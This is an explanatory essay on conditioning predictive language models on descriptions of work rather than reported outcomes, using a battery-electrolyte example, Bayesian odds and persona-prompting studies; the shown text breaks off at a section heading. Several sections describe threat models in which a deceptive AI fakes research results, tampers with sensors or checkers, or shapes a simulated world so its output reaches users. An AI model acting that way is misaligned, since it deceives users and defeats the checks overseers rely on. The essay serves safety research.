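# Conditioning predictors on processes and inputs instead of outcomes to avoid fabrication

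## What a predictor infers from a reported success

A large language model begins as a predictor, a model trained to output the most likely continuation of its input. Developers adjust it to give high probability to each next word in a huge body of text. A user then steers it with a conditional, which is whatever the predictor takes as given before it predicts, usually a prompt. If the prompt is the first page of a laboratory report, the predictor writes a second page.

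Some AI safety researchers would like to use this to obtain research that nobody has done yet. The user describes a world in which somebody has solved a hard problem, and the predictor writes what that person would have published. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines at length how to do this safely. A recurring difficulty in the paper is that a world can contain a report of success even when the report is false.

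Suppose a user wants a better battery and prompts a predictor with the opening of a laboratory report. In it, researchers report that a new electrolyte (the medium through which ions travel between the electrodes) let a cell keep 90% of its capacity after 5,000 charge-discharge cycles. The user hopes the continuation will name the electrolyte. This prompt is an outcome conditional because it states that someone reported the desired result. The probabilities attached to this example, here and in later sections, are illustrative rather than measured.

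### The world and the camera

Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictor as a network of hidden states that correspond to aspects of the world. The model uses these states to work out the most likely observations. They call the channel between the world and the observations a "camera". In a security system, the camera is literal. For a language model, it is the whole process that turns events in the world into data, including what people put on the internet and how developers scrape, filter and encode the text. A good predictor has to model the camera as well as the world, because its task is to predict what comes through the camera.

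For the battery report, the predictor therefore needs some knowledge of electrochemistry and of how laboratory reports come about, including who writes them, which results get published, and how often a striking result turns out to be wrong. The error rate matters for prediction because it affects later text, such as a failed replication or a retraction.

Given a prompt, a predictor infers which hidden states most likely produced the text, then predicts forward from those states. Hubinger and colleagues call the first step "back inference". For example, if someone discovers buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably already there yesterday. A sentence about how a project ended therefore changes what the predictor infers about how the project went. How the inference changes depends on what the predictor has learned. In another of their examples, the text reports that Evan Hubinger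 has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one with the information that he grew up in the Bay might infer an earthquake.

A predictor favours the most likely explanation of a reported success, which may not be the one the user had in mind. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) notes that conditionals sort outcomes by likelihood, "not optimality", so a request for a lot of paperclips produces a story about someone who buys them in a shop. Likewise, a doctored test log may be a much more likely explanation than a breakthrough in electrolytes.

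This account is an idealisation. Hubinger and colleagues told a sceptical reader of the forum version of their paper that the network and the back inference were "just conceptual handles", and did not claim that a model literally contains either. *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, by Hubinger and colleagues, calls the idea that language models are predictors at all "just an assumption". A later section discusses experiments that bear on this assumption.

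### Why a prompt can fix a record but not a fact

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system then picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might leave a fake on the pedestal or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor would be correct to predict the same footage in each case, since the camera really would show a diamond.

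Someone writing a prompt faces the same limit. They want to stipulate that the diamond is in the vault, but they can only stipulate that the camera shows it there. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, because it conditions on what a record shows rather than on what is true. It establishes facts only as far as the observations imply them. More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent ones, but they decline to rely on this because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. Even with more cameras, the prompt would still condition only on what the cameras show.

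A predictor treats the sentence "the cell kept 90% of its capacity after 5,000 cycles" as text from some document, even though it looks like a statement of fact when a user types it. The predictor has to infer, among other things, what kind of document the sentence came from.

Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, describes a similar case with a person in place of the diamond. The prompt introduces Alice as the world's best researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), and "Alice" then does well on a set of research tasks. Jermyn lists three characters who fit this record: a capable researcher who wants to help, a deceptive machine that plays along, and an overconfident human who happened to succeed. If the user adds that proof-checking programs and respected researchers confirmed Alice's solutions to open problems, the overconfident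 human becomes less likely. The addition lowers the probability of the deceptive machine much less, because the confirmations are only observations from the inferred world, where the machine could have manipulated the checkers.

A predictor may well have inferred whether a report is genuine, but it is hard to get it to reliably tell us when asked. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, it must have inferred the tampering. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of a weather-reporting AI whose wind gauge jams, so that the readings show "no wind" whatever the weather. If the developers score its answers against those readings, "no wind" gets a perfect score. Working out the actual wind improves its score only if they check its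 answers against another station. Training similarly scores a text predictor against the text it is given, whether or not that text is true.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent can learn to give the answers that people would judge true, which may match the honest answers during training. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that such training usually fails. Still, a user who cannot count on an honest answer has good reason to work on the conditional instead.

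### The odds that the success is real

How far to trust the inferred success depends on two probabilities, both of which the predictor estimates. The honest probability, p, is the probability that the outcome happens and someone records it. The fabrication probability, f, is the probability that someone or something produces a false record of the outcome. The electrolyte example uses p = 0.001 and f = 0.005, and assumes that laboratories record every real success. The two cases are mutually exclusive, because a record is false only if the outcome did not happen.

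Bayes' rule governs how probabilities should change in the light of evidence. Its odds form compares two explanations directly:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the success is real than if it is faked. For the bare report it equals 1, because both cases include a report by definition. The odds of real to fake therefore stay where they started, at 0.001 to 0.005, or 1 to 5. As a probability:

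p / (p + f) = 0.001 / 0.006 ≈ 17%

In a hypothetical million laboratories that all try to make the electrolyte, 1,000 succeed and truthfully report it, 5,000 falsely report success, and the remaining 994,000 report no success. A prompt that contains the report rules out the 994,000 and leaves 6,000, of which 5,000 are fakes. Conditioning on the report therefore raises the proportion of fakes from one in 200 to five in six.

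The conditional has also made the real success more probable by the same factor (about 167), so stating the success more emphatically does not help if a forger would be just as emphatic.

This result depends partly on the assumption that laboratories record every success. If they kept half of their successes secret, p would fall to 0.0005, and the chance that a reported success is real would drop to about 9%. The value of f would not change, because it counts only false successes that are on record.

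Any further evidence in the prompt multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. Writing L for that ratio, the probability that the success is real becomes:

L × p / (L × p + f)

With the illustrative figures, L = 5 brings the electrolyte to even odds, and it takes L = 45 to reach 90%.

The 17% reflects the predictor's estimates, which may be badly wrong about actual battery research. A predictor whose training text was full of battery scandals would probably have a larger f. Besides deliberate fraud, f includes unintended false records, such as those from a miscalibrated test rig. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about jokes and fiction, since a title like "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a real book. Their most serious candidate for the forger is a powerful AI hidden in the world the predictor infers, aVariant discussed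 in a later section.

If the user draws many continuations of the battery report, about five in six should continue a false one. These will contain a composition, a test protocol and a plausible curve of capacity against cycles, because a competent forger would have supplied them. Reading more closely may not help much, because the forger was writing for close readers.

### Fabrication and confabulation

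Even if the predictor happens to infer a laboratory where the electrolyte works, the user may still not learn its composition. A true report would state the composition, but a predictor that cannot derive it from its training can only write one of the many that would look right in such a report. This is confabulation, in which the predictor itself invents false content because it lacks the knowledge to write the true content. In fabrication, someone or something inside the inferred world makes a false record, and the predictor faithfully reproduces it.

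The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) contains a case that distinguishes confabulation from fabrication. In a story written by a model, a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not have the answer, in which case the error is its own, as in confabulation. Or it may have the answer but write the wrong one because the character would not know it or would lie. The lying character is the counterpart of fabrication.

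Fabrication and confabulation can look identical to the user, who in either case reads a recipe for an electrolyte that does not last, but they need different remedies. A reliable method for getting a predictor to report what it has inferred would expose a fabrication, because the fake is part of what the predictor has inferred. The same method would not produce a working recipe in a case of confabulation, because the predictor has no right answer to report.

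Writing on the subject sometimes assumes that the model won't confabulate. Jermyn, for instance, stipulates a model good enough to report the results of a chemistry experiment that nobody has done. With such a model, the main risk to a user is fabrication. Real models may not be that capable. Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to represent the immediate surroundings of a text's author in more detail than distant parts of the world, because simulating more of the world brings diminishing returns. Such a model could be good at imitating how battery chemists write but poor at working out what happens inside a cell over 5,000 cycles.

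To see how the two problems combine, let k be the chance that the predictor writes the correct recipe once it has inferred a real success, and set k = 0.1 for illustration. The chance that the user gets a working recipe is then one sixth of 0.1, or about 1.7%. A better conditional that removed every fake would raise this chance only to 10%.

None of the four measures in the following sections eliminates confabulation, because they change the odds that a reported success is real rather than fake but don't add to the predictor's knowledge. A more modest target may be easier to derive, but not necessarily. Some laboratory may be almost certain to achieve an outcome even though the predictor can't derive the recipe. Someone has to mix the electrolyte and cycle the cell to find out whether a recipe is right.

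### Where the four measures act

Each measure changes a different part of the calculation.

- A process conditional describes who works, with what resources and by what method, and leaves the result open; it removes the division by p + f, because the prompt no longer contains the report, and a description of a capable laboratory can also raise p.
- Requiring a trusted source lowers f, because fewer false reports get through a channel that is hard to forge or that checks what it publishes.
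- Requiring independent corroborating records, meaning records of the same event by different parties or instruments, raises L, because a forger would have to falsify all of them.
- Asking only for outcomes that are not too improbable compared with a fake raises p, because the user picks a target whose honest probability stands up better against f.

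## Describing who works and how, and leaving the result open

An outcome conditional states a result and leaves the predictor to infer what led to it. A process conditional instead describes who does the work and how. For the battery, the prompt would state who works on the electrolyte, what money and equipment they have, and how they test their cells. It would stop before anyone knows whether the cells last. The predictor then writes the report, including the result, which may well be that the cells failed to last.

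In a simple example from Hubinger and colleagues, a user conditions a model on an observation of a researcher starting a project, then asks for an observation of the outcome one year later. To produce it, the model has to predict what the researcher does in between. They use the example to show how much a conditional can do, and don't claim that it excludes fabricated outcomes. Whether it does depends on where in the chain of events a fabricator acts.

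### From inputs to record

A laboratory report comes at the end of a causal chain. The inputs (people, money, equipment and method) shape the work, the work produces a result, and somebody records the result. A fabricator needs to change only the last step, for example by writing that a battery cell kept 90% of its capacity after 5,000 cycles, regardless of what happened in the test.

A prompt that specifies the record of results makes a fabricator more probable. If the prompt instead specifies who works in the laboratory and how, the predictor predicts the results from those inputs, and fabricators appear about as often as they do in laboratories of that kind.

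Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Let S be any statement in the prompt. Once the predictor takes S as given, the fabrication probability becomes:

f × (probability of S if someone fakes the result) / (probability of S overall)

When S is the report of success, this gives the earlier factor of about 167. When S is "the laboratory employs eight electrochemists", the fraction is close to 1 and f stays near 0.005, because laboratories that fake results employ eight electrochemists about as often as other laboratories do.

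The argument works only if a fabricator has no more reason than an honest team to make S true. That won't always be the case, since a large staff makes a fake more believable. But if fabricators were twice as likely as other laboratories to have eight electrochemists, f would only double, to 0.01.

Process-based feedback applies a similar idea to training AI systems. People score each action a system takes instead of scoring the results, as in outcome-based feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) discusses a system trained on its users' reported satisfaction. Such a system can raise its score by changing what users will want later. Scoring actions does not prevent such changes, but it stops rewarding them. The paper also considers keeping the outcome score and penalising any tampering that people notice, but warns that this may fix the most visible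 cases without addressing the root cause. Adding "and nobody faked the data" to an outcome conditional has the same weakness. The comparison is limited because a predictor answering a prompt earns no reward.

### A process statement is also a claim

A prompt can no more guarantee the eight electrochemists than the diamond in the vault, because it contains only somebody's claim that they exist.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training data would separate claims from facts. The system would store most ordinary text as "someone claimed x", with the source and date. It would reserve plain statements of x for direct measurements, proofs and the like, and for hypotheses whose probability the predictor has to estimate. "The laboratory logs every test" would then be stored as someone's claim, leaving open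 whether the laboratory does so. The paper specifies what this sorting must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Developers of ordinary language models don't label their training text this way.

A discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models* makes a similar distinction for prompts. A user may condition on newspapers reporting that a problem has been solved, but not on the problem actually being solved. By that standard, a prompt about the battery team should contain a staff list, an equipment order and a test schedule rather than the sentence "the team is competent and well funded".

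Process documents, such as equipment orders, can be false too, but few people have a motive to falsify them. Someone who wants credit for a breakthrough gains much more from faking a capacity curve than from faking an equipment order, at least while the outcome is unknown.

### A staffed team with logged tests

Suppose the prompt describes a fully staffed team whose test machine logs every cycle. In our illustrative figures, the honest probability p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, because a better team succeeds more often. The fabrication probability f falls from 0.005 to 0.002, because a fake report would need a matching log.

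For example, 50,000 of the hypothetical million laboratories might fit the description. They might account for 500 of the 1,000 real successes but only 100 of the 5,000 fakes. The remaining 49,400 of those 50,000 would report no success.

A user who gives the predictor this description and draws 1,000 reports can therefore expect about 10 real successes, 2 fakes and 988 reports of an electrolyte that did not meet the target. Fakes make up 0.2% of the reports, compared with 83% under the original outcome conditional. The drawback is that nearly all the reports describe failures. Some of these may still be useful, for instance if they describe how the cells degraded, provided that the predictor can work this out and does not make it up.

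A predictor may still infer a result that the prompt leaves out. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay on making language models behave more like well-kept statistical models, points out that a model without chatbot training draws inferences from the structure of a document's header and from the details the header includes or omits. For example, if most training texts with a labelled author are academic papers, naming any author may make the model more likely to produce academic prose.

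The same thing could happen with the battery. Texts that open with a proud description of a team and its equipment may mostly be press releases, and companies seldom issue those about failures. The predictor would then predict a success because the prompt resembles a press release, even though it states no result. A monthly progress report is better because the laboratory has to write one whatever happens. The figures of 0.01 and 0.002 are based on the assumption that the prompt is a document of that sort.

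### Keeping only the successes

The user wanted an electrolyte, and 988 accounts of failure don't supply one. Drawing many reports and keeping only those that claim success turns the process conditional back into an outcome conditional.

Hubinger and colleagues use "conditioning" for any mechanism that produces a conditional of the model's original distribution, including prompts and further training. Discarding the reports that don't describe success is such a mechanism. The remaining reports have the same distribution as those an ideal predictor would write if the prompt had said "a staffed team with logged tests reported success", so the odds are the same whether the user selects for success before or after the prediction.

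With the new figures, a claim of success appears with probability 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, or about once in 83 draws. About 17% of those claims (0.002 / 0.012) are fake.

| Illustrative figures | Any laboratory | Staffed team with logged tests |
|---|---|---|
| Honest probability (p) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Fabrication probability (f) | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Reports of no success | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Draws per claim of success | 167 | 83 |
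| Fakes among the claims | 83% | 17% |

The objection is correct, but 17% fakes is still much better than 83%. The whole improvement comes from the description of the team. A process conditional that said only "a laboratory worked on an electrolyte" would leave the user in the middle column, with twice as many draws per claim and the same 83% fakes as before. Describing the team raises the odds of real to fake from 1:5 to 5:1, a factor of 25. The higher p contributes a factor of 10, and the lower f contributes the remaining 2.5. With these figures, describing a team that can do the work helps more than describing one that would find it hard to cheat, though other figures could reverse this.

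Users can also filter reports without noticing. A user who tries twenty descriptions of the laboratory and keeps the one whose reports look best has selected on what the reports say, and so has a user who stops sampling at the first exciting report. The finished prompt or saved report looks as if the user conditioned only on the process, but the chance that a report is fake may be far higher than 0.2%.

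Drawing reports first and filtering them afterwards shows the user how rare claims of success are, which the outcome conditional hides. If the user needs about 83 draws for each claim, then p + f is about 0.012, although this doesn't separate p from f.

### Checking outside the predicted text

After filtering, the user can mix the electrolyte and cycle a cell. This also selects on an outcome, but the outcome is now the behaviour of an actual cell. A false log written by a fabricator in the inferred world can't make a bad electrolyte work on the user's bench.

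Real-world checks also filter out most confabulated recipes. Suppose, as before, that the predictor writes the correct recipe in only one of ten cases where it has inferred a real success. Of the 12 claims among 1,000 predicted reports, 2 are fakes, 9 come from real successes but contain an invented recipe, and 1 contains a recipe that works, so only about 8% are useful. Now suppose that a bench test passes every working recipe and wrongly passes one bad recipe in twenty. On average, 0.55 of the 11 bad recipes will pass along with the 1 good one, so about 65% of the recipes that pass will work. A second test with the same error rate and independent errors would raise this to about 97%.

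A sentence in the prompt saying that another laboratory had repeated the test would not have this effect, because that sentence would be one more record from the world the predictor infers.

*Conditioning Generative Models* recommends the same step for mathematics. If a prompt says that a researcher has proved certain theorems, the user should ask for the proofs and run them through their own proof checker. The user could also generate whole textbooks several times from slightly different scenarios, compare the versions and then check them. Hubinger and colleagues are more doubtful. They note that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI, and they expect that any checking mechanism would still have weaknesses, especially if a person ever reads the output. A battery is a favourable case because the user can charge and discharge it, but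 there may be no comparable test for a theory of how to make AI systems safe.

### Statements that are hard to classify

To sort a doubtful statement, a writer can ask whether someone could have written it before the result was known, and whether the document would exist if the work had failed. If the answer to either question is no, the statement assumes at least part of an outcome.

Conditioning on "a careful team succeeded" does not avoid fabrication, because the phrase specifies an outcome as well as a process, and conditioning on success raises the share of fakes. If "careful" is as informative to the predictor as the details about the staff and the logs were, the share of fakes is 17%, the same as after filtering. The word is probably less informative, because a fabricator would also call his team careful.

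A track record, such as "a team with fifty earlier successes", is a list of past outcomes, and the prompt can establish only that those outcomes were reported. Suppose an excellent, honest team succeeds in 90% of its projects. It has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding in fifty out of fifty. A team that fakes a success whenever a project fails will report fifty out of fifty every time. The unbroken record is therefore about 194 times as probable from the faking team, and if one team in 200 is like that, the predictor should consider the two explanations about equally likely. The "Alice" prompts also rely on a record of this kind. It would be safer to say that the team succeeded in fifty of its eighty projects, since an honest team could easily have such a record. Better still, the user could describe the training and equipment that made the successes possible.

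Researchers who preregister a trial file their plan, including what they will measure, before they collect the data. "The team preregistered its trial" is a process statement because someone could write it on the day of filing. Conditioning on it should lower the part of f that comes from choosing a flattering measure afterwards, though it does little against someone who invents the data. "A preregistered trial showed that the cell kept 90% of its capacity" is an outcome conditional. A published article about a preregistered trial falls in between, because some teams never publish their failures.

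The phrase "a peer-reviewed paper" states no result but usually implies one, because editors tend to prefer papers in which something worked. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, an essay on when such predictions are worth running, considers a stronger case in which three named experts have approved a published paper's solution with high confidence. It classes this as "conditioning on successful results". The approval makes an honest mistake unlikely if the paper came about in the ordinary way, but conditioning on it raises the risk that a powerful AI in the inferred world arranged both the paper and the approval. A prompt that describes a manuscript sent to reviewers who have not yet decided leaves the result more open. How much protection the reviewers provide depends on provenance.

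### Jermyn's research proposals

The most developed process conditionals concern AI alignment research. Jermyn made several proposals in 2022, which differ a good deal in how much the predictor must take as given.

The mildest approach is to ask the predictor for the contents of a research forum five years ahead. This specifies little besides the date and doesn't assume that anyone has solved a problem. A misaligned AI has a small chance of having written some of the predicted posts, which the user can reduce by asking for a nearer date. How far ahead is safe depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, so asking for five years ahead today carries a different risk than it did in 2022.

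Jermyn next proposes steering the research with a prompt that describes researchers spending more of their time on the questions the user thinks most important. This is a process conditional because it changes what people work on without specifying what they find. Jermyn expects such a mild change to raise the predictor's probability of a deceptive AI only slightly.

In another variant, the user asks what researchers wish they had done. The suggested prompt introduces a note dated 2027, attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, about what he wishes the field had worked on five years earlier. Such a note doesn't imply a breakthrough, because people write about their regrets after failures as well as successes. Even a user who disagrees with the note can learn from it where a research programme might go wrong, without having to run the programme.

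A user could run all these requests side by side and use the answers to choose further questions. Jermyn warns against the shortcut of taking five years of predicted research, telling the predictor that it exists today, and asking for five more years. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the description of the starting point has itself become an improbable outcome.

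Working in parallel suits problems that split into parts. If a problem needs one long line of thought, the predicted researchers need more time, which gives somebody in their world a chance to build a dangerous AI. Jermyn therefore considers prompts describing events that would delay AI, such as a US ban on exporting designs for AI chips. New factories would take a few years to build, and such a protectionist policy would not be very surprising.

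#### The 2,000-year world

Jermyn's first proposal, the "Patient Research" prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models*, was far more ambitious. It describes a world that bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its economic output on alignment. These arrangements last until the year 4000, when researchers claim to have solved alignment and produce a textbook with proofs. Over the next century, people build proof checkers and use them on the book, and independent readers confirm, to the best of their ability, that it is correct. The predictor then writes the textbook.

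Most of this prompt describes a process, but the claim in the year 4000 and the confirmations are outcomes. Jermyn saw that this creates a weakness, because if 2,000 years are too few, the most probable worlds that fit the prompt may be ones where someone built a powerful AI after all, or where the researchers are confused. In the battery example's terms, the long process raises p, but if p is still too low, conditioning on the claim of success still selects fakes. Ending the prompt in the year 3999 and asking for a report on the state of the field would avoid that particular problem.

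Leaving the result open would not answer a forum commenter's objection to the process itself, which is that such a strange history is very improbable given the world as it is. The commenter thought the most likely explanation might be a deceptive AI that had taken over some years earlier and was now putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that somebody would simulate it and copy its output. The commenter preferred to ask only for worlds that are reasonably probable given the present one. A reply asked why a deceptive AI was more likely than humans happening to do something odd, given that the predictor's expectations come from its training data.

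The disagreement is about whether the manipulator has more reason than anyone else to make the process statement true. An ordinary fraud in a battery laboratory has no extra reason, but an AI that wants its text to reach the user does if it can guess what the user will ask for. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that it can guess perfectly. If the described world has probability x without a manipulator and probability 1 with one, the odds of a manipulator rise by a factor of 1/x. One laboratory in twenty fits the description of the staffed battery team, so under this assumption even that description raises the odds by a factor of 20. For 2,000 years of worldwide restraint, the factor would be enormous. A comment under the essay points out that the AI might have to guess among many possible requests, and if its chance of guessing right is smaller than x, the odds of a manipulator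 fall.

The process conditional protects well against fabricators who want money or credit in their own world, but much less against one that is trying to be predicted. Jermyn accepts much of this in later proposals, which use nearer and more likely worlds. When these proposals change history, they start with an event that delays AI, because a series of unlikely changes in human values would otherwise suggest that an AI was behind them.

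The same reasoning limits how much detail to include, because each added detail makes the described world less probable. According to the essay, specificity helps in planning but hurts in execution. The user should state the broadest condition that is sufficient. For the battery, "a laboratory that logs its tests" is better than a page of invented names and serial numbers.

Another commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that a predictor would simulate the 2,000 years, and suspected that the long preamble might only set the tone for the textbook. If so, the commenter saw no reason the prompt would be safer than asking for the book directly. The same doubt applies to every process conditional, because this report's account assumes that the predicted result depends on the described work. If the predictor only writes what usually follows such a description, the user gets a fabricated result written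 in the style of a good laboratory.

### Forged logs

The staffed team has a lower f partly because its machine logs every cycle, but someone who fakes the final report can also fake the log.

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to this idea when they discuss labels such as a document's web address. If a predictor is trained on labelled text, a label gives the user more control over the prediction than mentioning a newspaper's name does, but the label is still an observation that someone could fake or get wrong. A time stamp in a test log could also be faked or wrong.

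If the predictor ignores the logs, f goes back to 0.005 while the better team keeps p at 0.01, and one third of the filtered claims are fake. If fabricators are especially likely to mention their logs, so that f doubles to 0.01, half of the filtered claims are fake. Both shares are higher than 17% but well below the original 83%. Without filtering, fakes would make up 0.5% or 1% of all reports.

A user can limit the damage by quoting only the early part of a log. After 200 cycles, a cell that will last and one that will not may look much the same, so a fabricator has had little reason to interfere. An early log therefore shouldn't raise f, but it won't lower f either, because the laboratory can still forge the remaining 4,800 cycles. To lower f, the machine would have to send each reading somewhere out of the team's reach as it takes it.

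The user is also a forger, but outside the inferred world. Nobody employs the eight electrochemists, and whoever wrote the prompt made up the log in it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers users who write false press statements, news articles and research papers to describe the world they want. It leaves open whether a very capable model would recognize these as false. If the model did, it might continue with what usually follows forged laboratory documents, and f would rise.

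Hubinger and colleagues also note that the model might recognise the text as a prompt and predict how a person would extend it. They think that trying to hide the prompting from a capable model will probably fail. They hope the model learns to answer as if the described situation were real, even when it can tell that it is not. They consider this plausible but uncertain, and add that developers need to solve the problem anyway to make their models useful.

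Using real documents avoids some of the problems with invented ones. A user with a partner laboratory could give the model the laboratory's actual staff list and test schedule and ask it to predict the next report. The prompt then contains no fabrication for the model to detect, but this approach limits the user to laboratories that exist.

### When the worker is an AI

If a prompt specifies excellent work but not who did it, the predictor has to infer the worker. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game was that two exceptional humans had played it. By 2022, it was almost certain that an AI had. So the same prompt could lead a predictor to infer a different worker in each year.

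The chess game is real whether a human or an AI played it. An AI that actually develops an electrolyte and reports it honestly adds to p. The worry is that an AI with its own aims might write whatever serves them. A user who can't tell these two kinds of AI apart may prefer human workers.

A process conditional helps here because it can specify who does the work. "Two grandmasters meet in a tournament in 1990" leaves the quality of the game open but implies that humans choose the moves. "Eight electrochemists test a new electrolyte" is less effective at ruling out AI involvement. If the report is dated a few years from now, the model may predict that the chemists use AI to choose their candidates and write up their results. As AI improves, descriptions that once implied human work stop implying it, so the user has to say more about how the work is done.

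Filtering also makes this worse. Human chemists may have written the large majority of the predicted reports. But if AI systems are better at finding electrolytes, or at faking them, they will have written a larger share of the few reports that claim success, and a still larger share if the user keeps only the most impressive of those.

The user might say in the prompt that no AI took part. Like everything else in the prompt, this claim could be false, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a superintelligent AI could achieve its goals by influencing what humans write. The statement may also make AI involvement seem more likely. Jermyn considered prompts in which nobody ever consults a predictive model. He judged this so unlikely in a world that has such models that the predictor might treat it as evidence that a deceptive AI arranged it.

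An event that explains the absence of AI would be more believable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or even a nuclear war that enough researchers survive. The event does not have to be desirable, but it must not be too improbable by the model's estimate, which may differ from the user's. A model with a detailed understanding of international politics might assign nuclear war a probability near zero, in which case the prompt would make hidden manipulation more likely than the user intended.

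Restricting the work to humans also limits what the user can ask for. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. A better electrolyte may well be within that limit. If the user described human workers but asked for a result beyond it, p would be close to zero, and almost any report of success the user kept would be false.

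## What experiments show about stating the worker, the method or the target

A process conditional works only if describing the work changes the result the predictor writes. The experiments below cover parts of this problem, but none used a prompt like the battery report, where a reported success could be honest or faked. In some, researchers told a language model that an expert was writing and then graded its answers. In others, they trained agents to act as if they were about to reach a target score, which is an outcome conditional in a setting simple enough to count every success.

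### Two prompts to GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings, and set it to choose the most likely word at every step. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text that began by saying there is no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, since a document with that title is unlikely to contain a full solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model generated an introduction to a report that would present a full solution and a set of principles and strategies for beneficial AI.

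The label made a claim of success more likely, but the output doesn't show why. The model may have inferred a more capable author, or it may only have learned that technical reports open by announcing results. Hubinger and colleagues point out that they got an article claiming to solve alignment but didn't learn whether it was the model's best attempt. In the battery example's terms, the label raised p + f, and the text doesn't show how much of the increase came from p. Both prompts also state the outcome in the title, so the comparison doesn't test a process conditional.

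Each output was the first one they got, not the best of many, but one output per prompt is still only anecdotal evidence. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the ARC label, but they dropped that example after further tests left them unsure that the date had any effect.

### Naming an expert

A persona prompt, such as "You are a lawyer", tells a model who it is supposed to be. It is about the smallest process conditional a user can write, because it names the worker but not the money, equipment or method. Researchers have tested such prompts far more thoroughly than longer descriptions of a laboratory.

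*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested two chat models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Each prompt asked the model which answer it would choose if it were a particular persona, such as a high school computer science expert. On average, the models scored highest when impersonating an expert in the exact subject, lower as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated field. In the supplementary results, neutral personas such as "student" or "average person" did about as well as the neighbouring experts, so part of the spread comes from unsuitable expert personas lowering the score.

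On subjects where the model scored close to chance, the ranking mostly disappeared. An expert persona can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Another of their tests shows how far a persona can lower quality. ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier correctly identified about 4% of the photographs when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when ChatGPT wrote as a 20-year-old. The model had the same information about cars both times, but wrote what someone of the stated age might have said.

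Raising quality above the model's default is harder. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles against no role on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models. No role did significantly better, and some did worse. Roles from the same field as the question beat roles from other fields by only about 0.4 of a percentage point (a coefficient of 0.004).

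These two results are compatible because Salewski and colleagues mainly compared good experts with bad ones, while Zheng and colleagues compared experts with a model's ordinary behaviour. Developers had already trained all of these models to follow instructions and answer questions, so asking for an expert may add little to what they do anyway. A predictor that has only been pretrained, which neither study tested, might gain more, because by default it could be imitating anyone on the internet.

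Zheng and colleagues also picked the best role for each question in hindsight. This raised accuracy significantly, but their automatic methods for choosing a role in advance did little better than random choice. Some of the hindsight gain may be luck, since a model guessing independently among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 162 tries.

Newer work found a clearer loss of accuracy. In Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave 35/36 as the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's persona. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks graded by another model, long personas improved five of eight categories, including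 writing and extracting information from text, but worsened coding, mathematics and the humanities. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

The loss from long personas suggests that long process conditionals could also cause a loss. The finding may apply only partly, because a staff list at the top of a document describes a laboratory without telling the model to play a role.

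Other studies are more favourable or more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details such as names or colours frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that politeness to a model helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that it is hard to know in advance which will happen. The fourth report in that series (Basil and colleagues, 2025) is titled *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*.

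### Expert detail without more accuracy

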